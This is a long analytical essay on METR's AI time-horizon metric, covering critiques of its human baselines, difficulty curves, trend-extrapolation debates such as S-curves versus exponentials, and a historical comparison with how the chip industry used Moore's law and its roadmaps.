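The curve also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it does not have an even chance of success on each two-hour task, and retrying doesn't help with the ones it always fails.

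The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a gain on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. If GPT-5 had done somewhat better on long tasks, and this had flattened its curve from a slope of 0.565 to 0.5 without moving the 50% point, its 80% horizon would have dropped from 25 minutes to 20, even with the same results on short tasks.

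### What people take the number to mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. The most common misreading is that it means two hours of unattended work by the AI. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A series of small, separate jobs doesn't count as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could share the problems. METR wants each step in its long tasks to depend on what came before, as when fixing one fault in a complicated system exposes the next.

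People also read the time horizon as the length of job they can hand over to a model. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, objected to this in a METR research note on the measure's limits, published in January 2026. Some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes do serious damage or because checking takes a lot of work. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that figure means very little. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

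Kwa also wrote that the estimates were imprecise. METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate estimates because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, he saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

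A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer work that relies on looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon on software might then have a horizon of one to three minutes on navigating a website by eye. Even within software, the time a task takes a human does not always predict whether a model will succeed. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance jobs and found no relation between a job's price, which ought to track the hours it takes, and the models' success rate, and Kwa did not know why.

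His list also covers what happens as horizons lengthen. Doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the amount of work it takes over from people, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Projects that last months nearly always involve other people, but METR had no tasks in which the AI interacts with anyone. Kwa said the measure doesn't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who sees a manager every week or someone who works alone for three years.

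### Witkin's case against the baselines

These limits mostly concern how people use the number. In a 2026 critique, the writer Nathan Witkin attacked the number itself, especially the human timings that every point on the chart depends on.

Witkin objected that METR had only about three baselines for each task. The published totals support this, with 286 successful attempts on the longer tasks that people had timed, or between three and four per task. Individual timings of the same task vary a great deal. Witkin also objected that METR recruited people through its own network and paid them by the hour, which gives them no reason to hurry. The recruits were well qualified, with about five years' experience on average, and METR says it asks them to finish as fast as possible, but they are still a convenience sample. Kwa conceded that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be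 faster.

The most damaging figure in the critique came from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups of people on some repairs to METR's software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Both groups were competent, so the difference came from already knowing the code. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes would count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours if timed on contractors.

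METR argues that contractors are the right comparison because the AI also starts with no knowledge of the project. The AI's results on those repairs fitted contractors' times and were worse than maintainers' times would have predicted. The argument is a fair account of what the unit means, and METR now advises people to think of a new hire or a freelancer. But it does not support reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

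Witkin's next objection was that some tasks had publicly available solutions, which a model could have absorbed in training. The limited evidence on this favours METR. Some tasks were repairs to METR's own software, with no public solutions, and the models did about as well on these tasks as Kwa and colleagues expected from the contractors' times. If leaked solutions had accounted for much of the models' success, the models should have done worse on these repairs.

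He also pointed out that models did worse on "messier" tasks. Kwa and colleagues had scored the longer tasks on 16 features of real work that tests tend to lack, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of equal length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of progress levelling off on the messier half. However, even the messier half consisted of tasks a program could mark. When METR later judged the AI's output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

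Kwa gave a reason to expect that gap to last. AI companies train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, so they can train on any task a program can mark. METR is therefore testing models on the kind of task they are trained on most. To avoid overstating their abilities, it would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which Kwa said is hard.

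### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

The usual answer to complaints about the baselines is that errors in them don't affect the trend. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying every task's length by the same factor moves every point by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged. If contractors were five times too slow at everything, GPT-5's horizon would fall from 137 minutes to 27, but the doubling time would still be seven months. The forecast date for reaching any given horizon would be 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5) later, or about 16 months. If the contractors were 18 times too slow, the delay would be 29 months.

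So the disputed choices can change the level a great deal:

| Change in method | Effect on time horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of timings instead of geometric mean | up about 25% | METR |
| Failed human attempts included | up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| All timings wrong by the usual spread between people | up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |
| 80% success required instead of 50% | down by a factor of 4 to 6 | Kwa and colleagues |
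| Maintainers as the yardstick instead of contractors | down by a factor of 5 to 18 | Kwa and colleagues |

Errors in measuring task length bias the horizons in both directions. Hourly pay and unfamiliar code make tasks look longer, which raises horizons. Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, which lowers horizons. People who gave up after six hours, for example, would mostly have needed longer. METR excludes failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, which is plausible for some of the 272 failures but hard to believe for all of them.

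The doubling time is more robust. ErnestScribbler's variations on the analysis changed it by less than 10%. Kwa argued that even an error that grew with task length would matter little, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is 13.3 doublings. If timings were right for the shortest tasks but drifted until they were five times too long for the longest, the real span would be a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. A seven-month doubling time would then become about eight and a half months, a difference that shouldn't decide any policy argument.

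But this defence fails over short periods. Going from a two-hour horizon to a 16-hour horizon is three doublings. If tasks that METR lists as 16 hours really take eight, the increase is only two doublings, and a doubling time of four months becomes six. Tom Cunningham, Kwa's colleague at METR, similarly argued that because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a systematic error in estimating their length could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

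In one case, the choice of human baseline may also have changed the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real repairs to open-source software. Its task times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024. They suggested that the estimates fall short of contractors' times by more on easy repairs than on hard ones. If so, the kind of error that was supposed to be harmless halved the doubling time. The two sets also contain different tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

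ErnestScribbler also suggested that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. Outsiders cannot test this with the published data, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that would settle it.

A critic in Witkin's position can therefore accept the arithmetic about common factors and still ask how anyone knows that the factor is common. The factor would have to vary enormously to make much difference to the six-year trend, but there is no comparable answer for the speed-up since 2023, which is what now alarms people.

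### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Even with perfect timings, it would still be an assumption that a task which takes people twice as long is harder for an AI, and harder by the same amount at every point on the scale. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. Human time did well by this standard in the first collection, where its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. The one visible oddity was a jump in success between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones, but the two groups came from separate collections.

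Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined the assumption in detail in October 2026. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, which estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated each task's difficulty for AIs from its human time and the AIs' results on it. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead allowed a flexible curve, requiring only that it never turn downwards.

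The curve was close to straight except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 appears to have nearly quadrupled its ability but may have improved only slightly. To check whether the flat stretch was a quirk of their method, they repeatedly held back a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. Their curves predicted it better than METR's did. A simpler change that a METR researcher had already tried, giving every AI the same steepness s, also beat METR's headline method on all but one of 12 measures of accuracy.

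GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, near the bottom of the flat stretch. Anyone who fits a doubling time from 2023 onwards therefore starts in a range where small gains in ability produced large gains in time horizon, and some of the measured speed-up may be due to that. Nguyen and Fithian did not draw this conclusion or challenge the exponential growth in METR's estimates. They recommended publishing the difficulty curve alongside the time horizons, especially as METR and others move on to longer tasks.

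They had no more human timings than METR did, and for 29% of the tasks they had to use an expert's estimate because people's attempts were missing or unusable. A kink in the curve may therefore come from how hard AIs find these tasks, or from a mistake about how long people need.

Another option is to drop the unit. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the same family of statistics without tying it to human hours. This avoids the trouble with baselines and lets Epoch draw on far more tests. But the score means nothing to a legislator, whereas "two hours of work" is immediately meaningful, though legislators often misinterpret it.

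### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next version on 20 November 2026, with tasks far longer than the old ones and some that no program can mark. Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information and MIT Technology Review, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with the sevenfold METR measured in January for the period since 2023.

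Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both wrongly gave four months as the doubling time on the original plot. It was seven months, and about four is the later estimate for recent models alone. A reader of either article would conclude that the pace had barely changed.

The longer tasks deal with the old ceiling, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. Measuring them would mean hiring several experts for a week or more on each task, which would be very expensive, and about half of the experts might fail. The newest and steepest part of the line therefore rests on the least tested part of the scale, where Cunningham had warned that an error would distort the apparent rate of progress. The direction of any error is unknown, though skilled people commonly underestimate how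 long a big job will take, which would make the models' horizons too short.

METR also tried to measure judgment. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America and Faisal both relayed MIT Technology Review's account of the first exercise. Newsroom America wrote that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal wrote that none was good enough for METR to use, but added that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. If Faisal's version is right, the result was a near miss after a year of rapid improvement, and Newsroom America left out the information most relevant to predicting when AI will be able to do this work.

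Such results are hard to plot as a point on a chart. People have to score the judgment tasks, and there are so few that it is hard to tell how fast the models are improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI's abilities, welcomed the move to open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed.

Evidence from ordinary work suggests much shorter time horizons than the chart shows. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on jobs from its own employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures published by OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons at 80% success. He put the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The benchmark-based horizons were roughly nine hours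 for OpenAI, 33 times longer, and six hours for Google, 41 times longer.

Naam, an author and investor, did not have METR's measurements for these models, so he estimated them by converting scores on the Epoch index. Any error in the conversion carries over into his ratios. Employees also choose which jobs to give an AI and how strictly to judge the result, so the two sets of numbers measure different things. Unfamiliarity with the code could explain a factor of 5 to 18 between them, and stricter marking could explain some of the rest, so a 30- or 40-fold gap is surprising but not absurd.

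He also found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart. This is harder to explain away, because a constant difference between test tasks and real jobs would leave the two lines parallel. If the lines are moving apart, the doubling time measured on tasks a computer can mark is too short for the work companies want done. Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish that, but the comparison is worth repeating because it tests the slope, the part of METR's chart that its defenders have been most confident about.

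## Judging a forecast that its own industry acts on: Moore's law

People have argued about why the line in Moore's law stayed straight, but seldom about its unit, because counting the components on a chip is much easier than measuring an AI system's time horizon. The companies whose chips supplied the data points also used the line to decide what to build next, so it is hard to tell whether Moore's law was a good forecast or a schedule the companies kept to.

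### Five points and a forecast

Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components made each one cheaper. But a more complex chip was also more likely to contain a flaw that ruined it. Suppose any chip costs $1 to make. With 10 components and 90% of chips working, each component costs about 11 cents. With 50 components and 60% working, it costs 3.3 cents, and with 100 components and 20% working, 5 cents. The 50-component chip is the cheapest of these per component, but as factories learn to avoid flaws, the cheapest design has more components.

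Moore estimated that chips with 50 components had the lowest cost per component in 1965, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970. He then extended a line through five points, starting with a single component in 1959, to forecast that the number would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. The last point represented a chip that Fairchild was still developing, according to Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), which draws on interviews with Moore.

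Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a 2002 critical history, noticed that Moore had combined two arguments. On Moore's cost curves, the chip with the lowest cost per component had about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months. At that pace, the figure for 1975 would have been about 11,000. Moore got 65,000 by extending the line through actual chips, which he assumed also had the lowest cost per component.

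### The revision, and the 18 months that Moore never stated

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling implied about 65,000-fold. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to cleverer design, which wasted less of the chip's surface, and thought this could yield at most another factor of four. Without that contribution, 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling about every 21 months, and Moore suggested that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

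Starting from 64 components, doubling every year gives 65,536 after ten years, while doubling every two years gives 2,048. The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, gives about 6,500. Moore denied ever saying 18 months. He attributed the figure to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds, so it described computing performance, not the number of components.

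Tuomi tested the versions of Moore's law on Intel's processors, which went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion, and doubling every two years about 52 million. Tuomi concluded that the law had never been valid, since the doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade and about 33 months after the mid-1980s. That is too harsh on the two-year version, because the doubling time averaged 24.5 months over the 29 years, although anyone who relied on that version for a given five-year period could have been badly wrong.

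The evidence for the first forecast was also weaker than it looked. To show that yearly doubling had held until 1975, Moore used a 16,384-bit memory chip that Intel was about to launch. Tuomi pointed out that Moore's graph showed this chip with about 32,000 components, while his arithmetic assumed about 64,000. Intel soon withdrew the chip, and that type of memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it. Moore had been right to within a factor of two to four about the most complex chip, over a decade in which he expected thousandfold growth. That is impressive, but his forecast had been about the chip with the lowest cost per component.

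His 1975 graph also had no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that few products in those years came near the technical limit. Mollick thinks that chips from those years would have fallen below the line. Omitting them is defensible on a graph of the technological frontier, but selecting points because they are near an expected limit tends to confirm that limit. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in *Science* with a label that no longer mentioned "complex" circuits, and readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth in chips generally.

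### From a plot to a plan

Accounts differ on when the industry started to follow the line. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone had planned a business around the 1975 forecast. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool for pushing innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel needed other companies to develop the materials and machines for each new generation, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law to them. On the law's fortieth anniversary, Moore said he first saw it have an effect when Japanese companies entered the memory business (*Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*).

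Their entry followed a research programme that ran from 1976 to 1979. The Japanese government paid a quarter of a billion dollars, 40% of the cost, and brought together five electronics companies. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. Mollick describes how this competition fixed the pace, since both moving too slowly and trying to jump ahead were expensive. American companies tried out techniques meant for the following generation in their 64-kilobit chips and were delayed. Japanese companies improved their existing design and reached the market almost two years earlier. Prices fell quickly as production grew, so the latecomers had to sell at low prices while their costs were still high.

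In the United States this became a question of national security. In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended a joint effort by government and industry. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Reagan administration at first opposed the idea as improper industrial policy, but Congress backed it. The result was SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 chipmakers with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it public money. It aimed to lead the world in chip manufacturing technology by 1993, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989).

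SEMATECH's record is mixed. The US General Accounting Office judged in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* that American companies seemed to have stopped losing market share but would only draw level with the Japanese, and that it was unclear how much SEMATECH had contributed to the recovery. SEMATECH also put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, but GCA still closed, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*.

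SEMATECH's planners also started the industry's roadmaps. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, defines a roadmap as an agreed set of performance targets, the technical options for reaching them and a common path for research. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, two SEMATECH insiders, describes how the planning grew. After a first round of workshops in 1987 and 1988, a 1991 workshop drew up a plan to bring chip technology forward by about a generation by 2000. Chipmakers thought this was technically possible but doubted it would be profitable. In November 1992 Moore chaired a meeting in Texas where about 200 people from industry, government and universities set out what each of the next five chip generations would need, up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon, allotting 35% to lithography, the printing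 of the circuit. Suppliers could see from this what they had to deliver, by when and at roughly what cost.

The planners of the 1994 edition assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts objected, but according to Spencer and Seidel nobody could agree on how a slowdown would go, so the planners kept the old trend. They defined it as a fourfold increase every three years, equivalent to the 18-month doubling that Moore disowned. In their table, memory chips go from 64 megabits in 1995 to 64 gigabits in 2010, exactly ten doublings in 15 years. Transistor density on processors rises only from 4 million to 90 million per square centimetre, a doubling every 40 months. Part of the difference is that the planners expected memory chips to become much larger in area. European and Asian chipmakers joined at the end of the decade, and the roadmap became international.

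### Whether the law fulfilled itself

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and complained that economists and sociologists had treated it as a natural trajectory and hardly studied its causes. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who studied how expectations shape technology, argued that a promise becomes a requirement once an industry accepts it, because no company wants to fall behind. The historian Cyrus Mody has traced the effects of Moore's law on how American universities and research centres organised their work to serve the chip industry.

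The clearest mechanism is coordination. Suppose a new printing machine takes six years to develop and the light-sensitive chemical it needs takes four. Neither company wants to finish first and wait for customers. If both expect chipmakers to want the new generation in 2001, the machine maker starts in 1995 and the chemical maker in 1997, and the generation arrives on time because both expected it to. A shared date of 2002 might have worked just as well, and if so, their belief in 2001 changed the pace.

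Nobody can rerun the 1990s without a roadmap, so the size of this effect is unknown. Tuomi denied that the law drove the industry at all. He argued that chipmakers had unusual economic conditions, with demand for almost anything they could make, and that the law was defined so loosely that people could always find data to fit it. He is right about the definitions, but this matters less for the roadmap period, when suppliers worked to a table of line widths and dates that no one could reinterpret afterwards. Competition is a stronger rival explanation, because Japanese memory makers were already enforcing the pace before any roadmap existed.

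*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress were simply proportional to the number of researchers, an industry with its 1970s staff would now need about 36 years for each doubling. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questioned whether "harder" was the right word, since each doubling now adds millions of times more density than the doublings of the early 1970s did. Either way, the industry kept up with Moore's law by greatly increasing its research effort. That is what one would expect if companies were treating the law as a target, though they might also have done so simply because each new generation of chips was profitable.

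The industry's belief in its forecast was not enough to make all of it come true. The 1994 roadmap projected lines 0.10 micrometres wide and 16-gigabit memory chips for 2007. Chipmakers were selling products of the 0.09-micrometre generation by 2004, but 16-gigabit memory chips arrived only around 2018. If the forecast had been purely self-fulfilling, both predictions should have come true. Planning seems to have helped where suppliers could solve a problem by working to a common date, and much less where physics or the market limited progress.

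### The slowdown

In 2005 the US chipmakers' trade association, the SIA, expected the usual way of shrinking transistors to reach its limits around 2020. Its *2005 Annual Report* called for a major research programme so that American companies could continue "at the pace of Moore's Law". By then the number of transistors was still growing, but clock speeds, the benefit most people associated with the trend, had stopped rising much.

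The planners of the last international roadmap, published in 2016, expected transistors to stop shrinking in the early 2020s, after which chipmakers would have to stack them. *Looking to the Future*, a review written at the time, compared earlier roadmaps with the chips of 2016. It found that the roadmaps had somewhat underestimated how fast line widths would shrink and had failed to foresee how many other functions would move onto the processor. A broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced the series. Only four companies still made the most advanced chips, so there were fewer rivals to coordinate, and those four had good reasons to keep their plans private.

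In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, and within days Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it was alive and well. Huang was complaining that silicon was becoming more expensive, so buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money, whereas Gelsinger was counting transistors, including those on several pieces of silicon joined in one package. In late 2023 Gelsinger acknowledged that the doubling time was closer to three years. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and Huang disputed the part about cost.

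Whether Nvidia's own processors have kept pace with Moore's law depends on whether transistors are counted per package or per piece of silicon. The H100 of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Blackwell, in 2024, had 208 billion on two pieces, and Rubin, which Huang presented in January 2026, has 336 billion, again mainly on two. The count per package has therefore doubled a little over twice in four years, in line with Moore's revised forecast, while the count per piece of silicon has doubled only about once. The manufacturing process is improving more slowly still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025 and advertised about 15% more transistors in the same area than the previous generation for a typical design.

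### Reputations, and a quiet politics

The slowdown did not damage Moore's reputation. He had said repeatedly that no exponential lasts forever, and when he died in 2023 the obituaries treated the law as one of the great forecasts. The roadmap committees closed without scandal because the industry had less use for them. Intel suffered most. It had built its public image on keeping to the law, but its 10-nanometre generation, planned for about 2016, reached volume production only in 2019. Gelsinger left in December 2024, and in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company. Customers and investors were reacting to late products, and few blamed the graph.

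Critics of the policies that grew out of the graph also mostly did not dispute the graph itself. *DRAM Scam* (1992), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked SEMATECH as a subsidy to companies that already accounted for 80% of American chip sales, an argument that did not depend on the curve being wrong. Moore's law was used to argue for public spending, and acting on it did not require anyone to give up a profitable business, as the hockey stick did for coal companies, or to stay at home, as pandemic curves did. It was also easy to check, since anyone could buy the chips. Moore had publicly slowed his own forecast before events forced him to, and after that the law's loose definition made it hard to refute, so opponents had little to attack.

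### Looking for steering in other graphs

It helps to know whether the people who produce a steady trend's data points also plan their work around it. If they do, the trend may be more dependable while they have the money and the will to sustain it, but its past steadiness is weak evidence of what would happen if investors withdrew. A government could also slow such a trend by changing the targets or budgets behind it.

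AI companies supply the data points for METR's chart, which people often liken to Moore's. The best evidence that they are working to match its trend would be internal plans that set a time horizon for the next model, or orders for chips and electricity sized to reach one. No AI company has published anything like the 1994 roadmap. The closest public equivalent is OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that it was aiming for an automated research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Those targets describe abilities rather than time horizons on METR's chart, and rival companies did not commit to them.

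Companies' responses to disappointing models would also be informative. A company steering toward the trend line would add computing power or delay the release until the model was good enough, so few models would fall far below the line. Outsiders would struggle to see this in the published points, because intervals as wide as METR's can hide many such adjustments. Rising research budgets are weaker evidence, since companies would also spend more if they were only competing for customers.

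Steering is more worrying for AI than for chips. A chipmaker that aims for a transistor count still has to put the transistors on the chip, but an AI company could keep up with METR's line without making its models equally better at other work. It might do so without ever looking at the chart, since companies already train heavily on the kind of task METR uses. If the gap that Naam found between OpenAI's internal results and METR's trend keeps widening, that would be a sign that models are improving faster on METR's kind of task than on other work.

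## Judging how far an AI trend can be extended

To turn METR's line into a date, an analyst needs a starting point, a doubling time and the assumption that the doubling time will hold. That assumption matters most, but the data provide the least evidence about it.

### From a slope to a date

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to tasks that take a month of work, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. They counted a month as 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take a 35-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that would happen in late 2028. At four months per doubling it would happen in August 2027, and at 3.6 months, the pace METR reported this November, in June 2027.

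If the time horizons are all wrong by the same factor, the forecast date shifts by a fixed amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with how far ahead the forecast reaches. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a one-month horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving o1's horizon would delay the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

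The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over 5.1 doublings, that 20-day difference changes the forecast by more than three months.

The 2025 paper forecast that by around mid-2029 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covered noise in the data, but Kwa and colleagues said most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work. They also made a forecast based on seven models from 2024 and 2025, which moved the date to 2027, but said they had little confidence in it. So far it has been more accurate than the headline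 forecast. If the best models can now finish tasks that take about a working week, as Faisal reports, a working month is only two doublings away.

### Straight lines, hyperbolas and S-curves

Using AI models from early 2019 to March 2025, METR compared its exponential trend with a linear one, which adds the same number of minutes every month, and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either. An infinite time horizon is still meaningful, because an AI that could do any task a human expert can do, however long, would have one. Kwa and colleagues therefore expected growth to become faster than exponential if such a system ever arrived.

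A logistic S-curve starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR set it aside because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different fitted ceilings. On an S-curve with ceiling K, a horizon of h grows at the exponential rate multiplied by (1 − h/K). At a horizon of two hours, a ceiling of 200 hours slows growth by 1%, and a ceiling of 20,000 hours slows it by 0.01%. Measurements that may be off by a factor of two can't distinguish these cases. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

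### The Wharton S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged METR on this point in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They estimated that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

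The comparison of errors makes the S-curve look better than it should. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so predicting two seconds instead of four counted as much as predicting one hour instead of two. The Wharton researchers fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, where only the recent models with long horizons matter, and then scored both curves on that scale. Their curve also had three adjustable numbers to METR's two, and they tested it on the same points they had fitted it to. They acknowledged all of this and said the comparison was not fair.

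A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling. The fitted curve reaches that point in June 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one and a half to two hours, so it should level off at three to four hours. METR posted an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on 19 December, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the preprint's list of models stopped in November. That estimate alone could not rule out the curve, because its confidence interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

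*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared. METR posted its results for both on 20 February. It first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 in March after correcting a modelling mistake. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the level at which the S-curve should have flattened.

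OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did not beat its predecessor on METR's measure, though the blogger akimakimov noted in *AGI Progress Journal* that it had gained 13 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. One model's failure to improve is weak evidence when the intervals are this wide, but if METR had measured only GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the S-curve would have seemed to pass its first test.

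Opus 4.6's result could not rule out a second model by Ge and colleagues. This model multiplied two S-curves, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The first curve reached its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November update is the first real test of that forecast. Its doubling time of 3.6 months counts against the forecast, though the update used a new set of tasks.

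FAI wrote that the new releases had effectively debunked the paper. That is right about the simple S-curve, but the researchers said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On that account, the trend lasts as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and nothing since February has contradicted it. But their abstract made the stronger claim that the data did not support exponential growth even over short periods, and critics were entitled to hold them to it.

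Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, put the paper at the top of a list of slowdowns that forecasters had predicted too early, along with United Nations projections of birth rates and official projections of solar power. For a trend nobody understands, he proposed Lindy's law, the rule that things last, on average, about as long again as they already have. In the rule's simplest form, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

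The answer depends heavily on the start date. If the present pace began with reasoning models in late 2024, the chance is about half. The list is also one-sided because it leaves out people who correctly predicted a slowdown, as some did for computer chip clock speeds.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curve shapes to the earlier part of each of four records and scored their predictions for the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The records were METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line in its test is an exponential on METR's chart.

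Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The speed-up on Epoch's own index partly addresses the concern that the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale had exaggerated the speed-up on METR's chart.

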